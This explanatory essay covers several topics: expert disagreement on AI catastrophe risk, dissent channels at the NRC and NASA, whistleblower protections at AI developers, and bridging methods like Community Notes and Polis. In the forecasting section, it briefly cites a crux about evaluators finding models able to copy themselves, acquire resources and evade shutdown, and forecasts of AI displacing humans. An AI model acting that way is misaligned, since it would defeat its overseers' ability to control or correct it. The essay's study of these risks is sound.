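For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If someone whose reasoning they trusted became much more or less worried, the participants would probably infer that good new evidence had appeared, rather than simply follow the crowd. But the sceptics would barely change their views if AI safety researchers changed theirs. Asking whether those researchers will halve their estimates would therefore, in expectation, push the groups further apart, because the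 researchers probably won't, and the concerned group would then become more worried.

The best question for bringing the groups together was the first in the table: whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find those three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, who were the pair in the middle of the range on this question. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% while Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

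Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22%. At that probability, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

Even this small gain depends on whose forecast of the finding is used. At Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move her view in a particular direction. At Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The crux is useful mainly because Yael would be reassured if there were no such finding by 2030, and Blake thinks that outcome is more likely than she does.

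The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to later thinking it is 1%.

Opponents can also disagree about which way the evidence points. In one longer-range question, the researchers asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, because it would mean that AI had become very powerful. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, often because it would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI, and four saw no effect. A committee that agreed to wait for evidence like this could therefore still disagree as strongly after seeing it.

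### A longer view

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a thousand years. The researchers grouped extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population caused by AI that does not share human aims, and a collapse in average well-being caused by AI. The two sides' median probabilities that at least one of these would happen were much closer over the thousand years than before 2100.

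| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. However, the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Sceptics argued that machines would struggle with a long tail of difficult tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

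Timing is therefore a large part of the dispute, but not all of it. The median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%. The agreement about the next thousand years may also be weaker than it looks, since nobody has a track record on such questions and many participants called their long-range forecasts speculative.

For overseers, the difference in timing may matter more than the similar totals. A regulator who expects the danger before 2050 and one who expects it after 2200 would set very different deadlines. But several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". People who disagree about the risk could therefore still support the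 same safeguards.

### Why they stayed apart

Misunderstanding explains at most part of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, members of each group summarised the other group's best arguments, and the summaries mostly matched the arguments that group had made. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

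That omission matters because the two groups started from opposite defaults. Sceptics reasoned that extinction requires a long chain of things to go wrong, while many in the concerned group reasoned that survival requires a long chain of things to go right. If a chain has five steps and each has a 60% chance, the whole chain has about an 8% chance, so the first approach gives an 8% chance of extinction and the second an 8% chance of survival. Both calculations are correct, and the answer depends on which outcome a person thinks needs special conditions.

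Such defaults act as different priors, which in theory are enough to keep well-informed people in disagreement. The concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, while the sceptics thought of how slowly societies usually adopt new technology. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics generally saw the world as more resilient. Eight weeks of conversation gave neither group much new evidence about which comparison fits AI.

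Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group gave them more weight. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments in general or only about AI, in which case they might be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, even if she usually doesn't. A third thought that if an argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. The researchers could separate these possibilities by giving both groups long arguments about unrelated subjects, but this study did not do so.

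The institute's choice of participants must have contributed to how little their views moved. It picked people for their strong disagreement, and the sceptics had already taken part in a tournament without being persuaded. An undecided official might have moved further in eight weeks. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because the much broader group in the 2022 tournament hardly converged either.

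One weakness of the method is that participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the crux questions, and more time could reverse their answers. One question asked how two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, would affect the risk of catastrophe. In ten minutes, the median concerned participant said they would raise it to 37%. When the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour, the answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Participants may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. The median concerned participant expected a package of new US policies to change their estimate by only a few percentage points, yet one person halved an estimate of 60% during the study, partly because of growing public attention to the risk.

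Each group had only 11 people, so the researchers could not reliably rank most of the cruxes. The results give good reason to doubt that more conversation alone would have settled this dispute, but they are much weaker evidence that no better crux exists.

### What has happened since

AI progress soon tested the near-term forecasts from 2022. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to AI benchmark results that then occurred. In the institute's own review, this was their average across four such results, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

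Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. This is a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will advance, one of the two sides' main disagreements. It is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would want to kill people or could kill everyone. The institute's review found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw.

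Most of the crux questions from 2023 run until 2030, and recent events show how much their wording matters. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity bears on the best crux but does not settle it, because that question requires an outside evaluator to find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post had already pointed out that one of these conditions would be much harder than the others for a model that needs specialised servers. The US government's review of Astra before release was also voluntary, so it would not count as compulsory testing. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be the most direct way to find out whether events since 2023 have changed anyone's mind.

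In a later study, published in 2025, the institute used conditional forecasts to examine a narrower danger. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing then indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

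The epidemic study had a clearer trigger than most of the cruxes from 2023, and the experts had stated in advance what it would mean to them. An oversight committee could record its members' expectations in the same way. If a member has written that a test result would raise her estimate to 1.5%, and that result arrives, her colleagues can ask her to adopt that figure or explain what has changed.

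## How can staff inside a regulator contest a decision?

Many of the people who know a technology's faults best, such as inspectors and test engineers, have no vote on decisions about it. An inspector who thinks her agency has made a mistake must challenge the managers who assign her work and write her appraisals. A dissent channel gives her a formal way to contest the decision and receive a reasoned answer.

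### Two routes at the US nuclear regulator

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have two formal ways to contest a decision. They can use non-concurrence, under rules set by NRC (2020), to object to a draft document. They can file a Differing Professional Opinion, under rules set by NRC (2023), to object to a position the agency has already adopted.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing Professional Opinion |
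|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or who must sign it | Nearly all employees, and contractors |
| Who reviews | A coordinator | A panel, normally of three experts |
| Who decides | A senior manager above the person signing the document | The head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy |
| Time limit | None, but the document normally waits for the answer | A goal of 135 business days |
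| Appeal | None, but the employee can refile as a Differing Professional Opinion | To the agency's top staff official or the commissioners, with a goal of 77 business days (employees only) |

Both routes normally require staff to try informal discussion first. An employee who then files a non-concurrence explains her reasons and proposes an alternative. The coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her and drafts a written answer if she wants one. Everyone due to sign the document sees the completed form, and those who have already signed may withdraw their support, so an objector can win over her colleagues even if her managers disagree.

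She also has some bargaining power, because the signer can issue the document before the review ends only in rare circumstances, and only after consulting the head of the enforcement office, which runs both channels. Managers must not blame her for the delay. The decision-maker has also changed since the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), when the manager responsible for the document wrote the response and the signer decided whether that response was good enough.

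A Differing Professional Opinion gets a more independent review, by a panel of three. The person filing it can nominate panel members, and one normally comes from her list. The chair normally comes from outside the office that will make the decision, and no panel member should have authority over the filer. The panel must ignore her qualifications and possible motives. It has 75 business days to report, and the decision-maker then has 30 to give a written decision with reasons. But the panel only advises, so the head of an office can reject its conclusions about that office's own position. An appeal doesn't bring a new panel, and the decision on it is final.

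The whole process should take about ten and a half months, including the 15 business days allowed for filing an appeal. The NRC treats its time limits as goals and allows extensions.

Staff who use either channel can ask for the records to be published, but management decides whether to publish them and what to remove. The records are also subject to freedom-of-information requests. The Differing Professional Opinion programme does not accept anonymous filings. An employee who wants to hide her identity can file through a manager who agrees to act for her, although the agency cannot guarantee confidentiality.

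The rules forbid managers and colleagues from retaliating against anyone who takes part, and anyone who retaliates may face discipline. An employee who suspects retaliation can complain to the inspector general, file a grievance or go to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers. Her supervisor may still pursue a personnel action unrelated to her dissent, and the two sides may disagree about whether it is unrelated. She must also carry out her assigned work on the decision she opposed.

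### What changed in 2023

The 2023 revision added "rapid resolution" to the Differing Professional Opinion programme. The non-concurrence process had included it since 2020. The programme manager brings the objector and the decision-maker together and tries to settle the matter within ten business days. If they agree on what to do, the objector withdraws the filing and the case closes. Otherwise, the formal review continues.

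The revision also introduced a "tiger team", a pool of experts from across the agency who can assess a new filing quickly. They may advise on how urgent the filing is, whether it repeats an old complaint and who should sit on the panel. They can also suggest a panel of more or fewer than three members, but they do not replace the panel.

These changes grew out of a review by the agency's enforcement office. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two channels from interviews, surveys and written comments. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the process worked, and those who decided cases about how much time it took. Harrison called reconciling these demands the project's biggest challenge.

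Rapid resolution could help both groups, since an objector might get a change within weeks. But it also puts her in a meeting with a senior official before an independent panel has examined her case. If she feels outranked and withdraws a sound objection, few people will find out, because the agency keeps the files of withdrawn cases internal.

### An inspector's challenge at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, used both channels to contest how the agency had handled earthquake risk there. In 2008, scientists had identified the Shoreline fault close to the plant. The owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, later reported that this fault and two others nearby could shake the site harder than 0.4 *g* (0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity), the level of one of the earthquakes in the plant's licence. The company had separately analysed a 0.75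 *g* earthquake on the larger Hosgri fault.

NRC managers reasoned that the plant was safe because the new estimates fell below 0.75 *g*. Peck replied that the Hosgri analysis used different methods and less demanding assumptions, so it could not show that the equipment met the 0.4 *g* requirement. He wanted the agency to enforce the licence, which could have meant shutting the reactors until the company proved they complied. Both sides accepted that the faults could produce more than 0.4 *g* but disagreed about which analysis the company had to satisfy, so more earthquake data would not have settled the dispute.

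Peck filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in 2012 and, when that failed, a Differing Professional Opinion in July 2013. The panel did not support him, and the head of the reactor regulation office rejected his case in May 2014. He appealed in June, and the Associated Press reported on his confidential filing in August. The NRC's executive director rejected the appeal in September, about 14 months after Peck filed the opinion, and the agency then published the case file.

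The agency did not change its position, but Peck obtained a written explanation and a review by people outside the original dispute. Publication also let outsiders examine both arguments. The plant's continued operation does not prove the managers right, since such strong earthquakes are rare.

### How often staff object, and what holds them back

Few people use either channel. Charts in NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* show at most 25 non-concurrences a year from 2007 to 2019, and at most ten Differing Professional Opinions a year. Harrison estimated that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year.

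The number of filings might fall because managers have begun to settle disagreements earlier or because staff have given up, so Harrison rejected it as a measure of success.

The best count of outcomes dates from 2002, when NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* reviewed all 47 cases filed since 1994. At the time, staff first filed a "view" and could then pursue it as an "opinion". The reviewers were looking for people who deserved recognition. They recommended awards for two people whose filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions, and letters of commendation for five others. They found that the agency had already adequately recognised another six.

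At least two of the 47 filings (4%) changed a decision, and the reviewers thought 13 (28%) made a contribution worth recognising. The share that changed decisions may be higher, because the reviewers did not report whether the other 11 contributions did. Five of the six reviewers were senior managers, and the sixth represented the staff union.

Delay was a persistent complaint. At the time, the agency aimed to answer a differing view within 49 calendar days, but it often took longer. Offices passed cases to one another, panel members put other work first, and the issues grew during the review. One filer said that taking more than 60 days signaled that the issue was unimportant. The reviewers recommended a limit of 120 calendar days. The present goal is 135 business days, or about 189 calendar days, nearly four times the old one. A longer limit may be more realistic for complex cases, but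 meeting it would not mean that staff get answers sooner.

Fear of retaliation was just as persistent. Reviews in 1987, 2000 and 2002 found that some people who had filed objections thought doing so could damage their careers. The 2002 reviewers did not establish whether this fear was justified, but recognised that the fear alone could discourage others from objecting. The inspector general's 2010 audit of the non-concurrence process also found that some staff hesitated to use it.

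Auditors from the NRC Office of the Inspector General tried to interview everyone who had filed a non-concurrence or handled one as a manager, and spoke to 43 people. About 70% misunderstood their own rights or duties. Some who had filed did not know they could ask to have their names taken off a document. Of the 17 objectors interviewed, 11 were in the top grade of the general pay scale or in senior posts above it. This may be because junior staff were more afraid to object, or because senior staff reviewed more documents. The auditors interviewed only people who had been involved in a case, so the audit cannot show how many others stayed silent.

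### NASA after Columbia

NASA's dissent process grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers worried that a piece of foam had damaged the wing and asked for images of it, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigation board found that NASA's culture had stifled differing opinions.

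NASA's project-management rules now give anyone who disagrees with a decision three choices. She can accept it, disagree but support it fully, or raise a formal dissent. If she dissents, she and the people she disagrees with write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present it together to the next level of management. If she is still dissatisfied, she can take the dissent higher, up to the head of the agency.

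This is quicker to start than an NRC review because nobody has to appoint a panel. The joint account also works somewhat like the search for a double crux, since each side must state the other's position in terms the other will accept. NASA separates the managers responsible for a project's cost and schedule from the engineering, safety and medical officials who judge its technical risk, so an engineer can raise a concern with someone whose job doesn't depend on launching on time. Harrison also found that NASA offered staff a way to raise concerns anonymously and an ombudsman, an official who helps people resolve complaints informally. He recommended that NRC use an ombudsman too.

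Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements in June 2024, when several of its thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring them home safely, but many NASA engineers and safety officials were not convinced that anyone understood the fault well enough. After weeks of argument, NASA decided in August to send Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

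NASA published its own investigation of the flight in February 2026. The investigators criticised the agency's leadership and culture as well as the spacecraft. They found that arguments about how to bring the crew home had deteriorated into unprofessional conduct, and some staff said that leaders had dismissed views that did not fit their preferred outcome. More than 20 years after the Columbia accident, staff had a written right to dissent, but some still felt that their managers were not listening.

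Yet those who doubted the capsule got the decision they wanted. The empty capsule's safe landing does not prove them wrong, since even a risky return would usually end safely. The case suggests that dissent that managers handle badly can still affect a decision, but it offers little evidence about the formal process, because much of the argument took place in ordinary technical meetings.

### Safety staff at AI developers and regulators

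AI developers mostly give their staff ways to report misconduct or danger rather than a right to contest a judgement. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process for reporting possible breaches anonymously, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for reports about the official in charge of the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* directs employees with concerns about breaches of the framework or its implementation to an internal reporting policy. Neither document provides for an independent panel, a deadline for a reasoned answer or an appeal.

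Suppose the security lead who estimates a 10% risk of severe failure works for a developer, and its leadership accepts the engineer's estimate of 1% and releases the model. If the company followed its own procedure, she has no breach to report. At the NRC, she could file a Differing Professional Opinion, nominate a panel member and receive a written explanation of why the agency preferred the lower estimate.

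California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within their company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

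Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. The security lead could use this law if she had reasonable cause to think the danger was specific and substantial. A 10% estimate that rests mainly on her own judgement might not qualify. The law does not require the company to explain why it disagrees with her.

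In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employers with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months of acknowledging it. These deadlines are much shorter than the NRC's, but they apply to reports of lawbreaking.

Staff at the EU's AI regulator, the AI Office, have something closer to a dissent channel. They work for the European Commission, whose staff rules let an official object to an instruction that she considers irregular or likely to cause serious difficulties. If she objects in writing, her superior must reply in writing, and she can refer an unsatisfactory reply to the next level. If that level confirms the instruction in writing, she must carry it out unless it is clearly illegal or breaches safety standards. Her own superiors handle both stages. The procedure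 covers instructions she receives, so it may not help an evaluator who disagrees with a colleague's assessment of a model.

### Do these channels affect decisions?

Dissent channels arguably let an agency record objections and carry on as before. At NRC, the panel cannot bind the decision-maker, and the final appeal stays within the agency. The senior managers Harrison interviewed largely agreed that they would keep both channels even if no filing ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing. A hearing alone may not be enough for an employee deciding whether to risk her career by filing.

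The low rate of changed decisions is weaker evidence against formal objection procedures than it seems. Staff normally file a formal objection only after informal discussion has failed, so the cases that were easiest to win have already been settled. The final document also omits some later successes, such as when an employee withdraws her filing after rapid resolution or signs a draft because her colleagues have corrected it. Managers may also take more care over a draft because they know someone could file against it, though nobody has measured this effect.

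The share of contested decisions that an agency changes doesn't show how well it recognises sound objections. Suppose two agencies reject every unsound objection. At the first, 10% of objections are sound and the agency accepts 80% of those. At the second, 40% are sound and the agency accepts only 20% of those. Both agencies change 8% of contested decisions.

A filing can also have an effect without reversing a decision. In the early 1990s, the NRC engineer Joram Hopenfeld challenged the agency's approach to cracked tubes in steam generators, which carry heat from a reactor's cooling water to its turbines. In 2001, a group from the agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety accepted that plants could keep using the disputed repair criteria, but found that several of his concerns deserved more research. The NRC added that research to its plans. By then about ten years had passed,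 which would have been too long if the danger had been urgent.

Harrison found that the NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to check the other concerns. He recommended that the agency record which filings made a positive difference. A stronger test would give outside experts a sample of closed cases with the agency's verdicts removed and ask them which objections were sound. If the agency had rejected most of the objections the experts judged sound, the sceptic would have a much better case. The experts could still be wrong, and they could not assess objections that staff were too afraid to file.

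## Can bridging find positions that opposed groups both accept?

In bridging, people judge statements separately, and a formula picks out those that usual opponents both support. It doesn't depend on persuasion, unlike a formal dissent, where an engineer has to persuade the official who will decide it. The best-studied example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays the ones that win support across political lines. Facebook's owner, Meta, now runs its own version, which its *Community Notes* describes as an alternative to relying on fact-checking organisations.

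### How Community Notes chooses

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then fits a model to all the ratings. For rater *u* and note *n*, it predicts

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is after the model accounts for the other terms. The last term represents viewpoint. It multiplies the rater's position *f* on an axis by the note's position, so it is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

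The software places people close together on the axis if they rate the same notes alike, without anyone specifying what the axis means. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the results with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the axis captures the main political divide in each.

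X displays a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40. *Birdwatch* (2022), which set out the original algorithm, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) both give this threshold. To fit the model, the software minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each *i* and 0.03 times the square of each *f*. Because the penalty on *i* is heavier, the model attributes a note's good ratings mostly to viewpoint when viewpoint could explain them.

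In a small example, three raters lean left and one leans right. Their positions come from earlier ratings, all four are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and *μ* is 0.2.

| | Ann (−1) | Beth (−1) | Cara (−1) | Dan (+1) | "Helpful" votes | *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 0.29 |
| Note B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.60 |

If X displayed every note that more than half the raters called helpful, it would display A and not B. Bridging does the opposite. The model estimates how a rater at the midpoint of the axis would judge each note. For A, the left's average is 1 and the right's is 0, so the midpoint is 0.5. Subtracting *μ* leaves 0.3, and the penalties reduce that to 0.29. For B, the averages are 0.67 and 1, so the midpoint is 0.83, and the same steps give 0.60. Both notes have an average rating of 0.75, but the model gives Dan's opinion as much weight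 as the three left-leaning raters' opinions combined.

The full system has further checks, including a limit on how far a note may lie from the centre. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X displays it.

### Which divide to bridge

A single axis can represent only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second axis made its predictions of unseen ratings about 6% more accurate, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because the topics furthest along it are Covid vaccines and the war in Ukraine.

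They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutional trust, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second axis to the model would not by itself get the more divisive notes displayed, because they would still score poorly under X's present rule. X would have to decide whether a note must win support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is more lenient.

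An oversight body would face the same choice. A proposal might have support from both industry and campaign groups, yet divide engineers from lawyers.

### Polis and the Uber dispute in Taiwan

Polis, an online tool for large consultations, applies bridging to opinions about policy. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They cannot reply to each other, which prevents quarrels but also stops them from asking what a statement means. The software sorts participants into groups by how they vote. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that it does this in real time, which would otherwise require teams of trained facilitators. They also warn that condensing thousands of contributions can lose minority views.

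Christopher Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, described its "group-informed consensus" score in 2021. For each group, the software calculates

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2),

and multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20, and everyone votes.

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall | Score |
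|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Statement Y | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.47 |

Y ranks higher although fewer people agree with it, because the score multiplies the groups' support and so falls sharply if either group objects.

In late 2014, Taiwanese officials and volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, set up a consultation process called vTaiwan. The next year it used Polis to discuss Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without professional licences. Participants split into groups for and against Uber, but some of the statements they added won support from both groups. About 95% of participants agreed that the government should use the dispute to press taxi companies to match Uber's quality of service. Officials then discussed the results with Uber, taxi drivers' representatives and academics at a public meeting,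 so the agreement did not come from the software alone.

In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that could take bookings through apps and did not have to be yellow. Drivers still needed professional licences. Uber continued its unlicensed service until the government sharply raised the fines. The company then suspended operations in early 2017 and returned about two months later using licensed rental-car companies. In 2019 the transport ministry restricted that arrangement, and Uber moved towards working with licensed taxis. The consultation influenced the rules, but agreement among the participants did not make Uber comply.

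By 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its supporters counted government action on about 80% of them, though action did not necessarily mean adopting the recommendations. Ministries did not have to follow the results, and they used the process much less in later years.

Statements with broad support can also be too vague to settle anything. All four members of the release committee would agree that a company should test its model thoroughly, but they would still disagree about whether to release it. Drafting more specific proposals is a separate task, which Google DeepMind has attempted with an AI system called the Habermas Machine.

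### Are the displayed notes accurate?

Expert checks of Community Notes have been favourable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, but the study appeared in a medical journal, *JAMA*. The study covers only one subject, on which good sources are often available.

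The 97% figure also does not show how much bridging contributed, because most people who write notes about vaccines may be careful anyway. To measure bridging's contribution, experts would have to check a sample of notes without knowing their ratings and compare the notes that bridging selects with those a simple majority would select.

Researchers can test the algorithm more directly in simulations, where they decide in advance which notes are good. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes and is very sensitive to biased raters. How often it suppresses such notes on X depends on whether real raters behave like the simulated ones.

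### Effects on posts, missing notes and delay

Notes appear to slow the spread of misleading posts. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears, and Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average (both cited by Miller and colleagues). Chuai and colleagues also found that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly double. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about 50%, but one attached after about 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%.

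X never displays most notes. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed only notes that had enough ratings, and found that X had displayed 10.85% of them. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. Both sides dislike fraud, so notes about it win support easily. Some of the notes that X hasn't displayed have too few ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten.

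Reports of delay differ because researchers measure different intervals. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the disinformation research group ISD, gives a median of more than 15 hours from a misleading post to the appearance of a helpful note. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* measures from when the note is written, and finds a median of about six hours to a first verdict for notes that receive one. Fortune (2025) reported that the average time for a note to appear fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, but a few very slow notes can raise an average far above the median.

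Some of the delay is deliberate. X made notes wait at least 30 minutes before appearing, and up to 180 minutes if they seemed likely to lose their helpful status, so that more raters could respond first.

### Notes written by AI

X has accepted notes from AI systems since September 2025, although human raters still decide which ones it displays. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day had risen 86% a year later. Their system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI, so AI writers seem to be covering many posts that people would have missed.

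Raters across the political spectrum seem to like AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. But X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

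R Street Institute found the opposite pattern across the whole programme, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI and human writers choose different posts, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of their writing.

All these results measure whether raters accept a note, not whether it is true. The developers of the Community Writer trained parts of it to predict which notes people will find helpful, and it can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. It also checks whether sources support a note, but its ratings don't show how well those checks work. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If such systems rely on the same mistaken source or share a flaw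 in reasoning, the same error could appear in thousands of notes.

### When does support from both sides suggest truth?

Bridging guards against mistakes that come from loyalty to a faction, because a false claim that flatters one side will usually annoy the other.

Suppose half of all proposed notes are accurate, and each side approves 80% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones. A note that one side approves then has a 73% chance of being accurate. How much the other side's approval changes that chance depends on how the two sides' errors are related.

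| Relation between the two sides | Chance that a note both approve is accurate |
|---|---|
| No inaccurate note wins over both sides | 100% |
| Each side errs independently | 88% |
| Both sides approve exactly the same notes | 73% |

If both sides have the same blind spot, one side's approval adds nothing to the other's. This happens when an industry representative and a campaigner both rely on the developer's own tests, even if they disagree about everything else.

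Bridging can also suppress true claims. If one side approves 90% of accurate notes on a subject, the other approves only 10%, and they judge independently, both will approve about 9% of them. The few notes that appear may be very reliable, but a note's absence does not show that it is false.

ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished on X. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined notes about four elections in the US, Britain, France and Germany, and found that X was less likely to display them than other notes. They argue that this follows from the design, since a system that requires support from both sides will act least where the sides disagree most. A correction that half the audience rejects might persuade few people, which is a reason for a platform not to display it but a poor reason for a safety regulator to ignore a warning.

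Positions in a value disagreement should not be judged by whether they are true. If the engineer and the public-interest member accept the same release conditions, their agreement is useful evidence that the plan can last, but not that their 1% estimate is correct. An oversight body should therefore ask members separately whether they believe a claim and whether they could accept a plan.

### What could a panel of ten regulators use?

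A model could not reliably learn a ten-member panel's axis of disagreement from the panel's own ratings. With one axis, the model that Andreou and Sirivianos refitted has about 31 ratings for each number it must estimate. Ten regulators rating 20 proposals would produce 200 ratings from which to estimate 61 numbers, or about three ratings for each. With so few, a coincidence could easily look like a faction. When Andreou and Sirivianos randomly shuffled the real ratings, their two-axis model still found two axes of about equal size, although these were useless for prediction.

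The panel could instead name its groups beforehand and use the Polis score. Suppose five members come from agencies that promote an industry and five from agencies that regulate its safety. A proposal with support from all five promoters and two safety officials scores 0.37. One with support from four promoters and three safety officials scores 0.41, so it ranks higher, although both have seven votes. If one more safety official supports the first proposal, its score rises to 0.49 and the order reverses. With so few people, requiring a majority in each group would be simpler and clearer.

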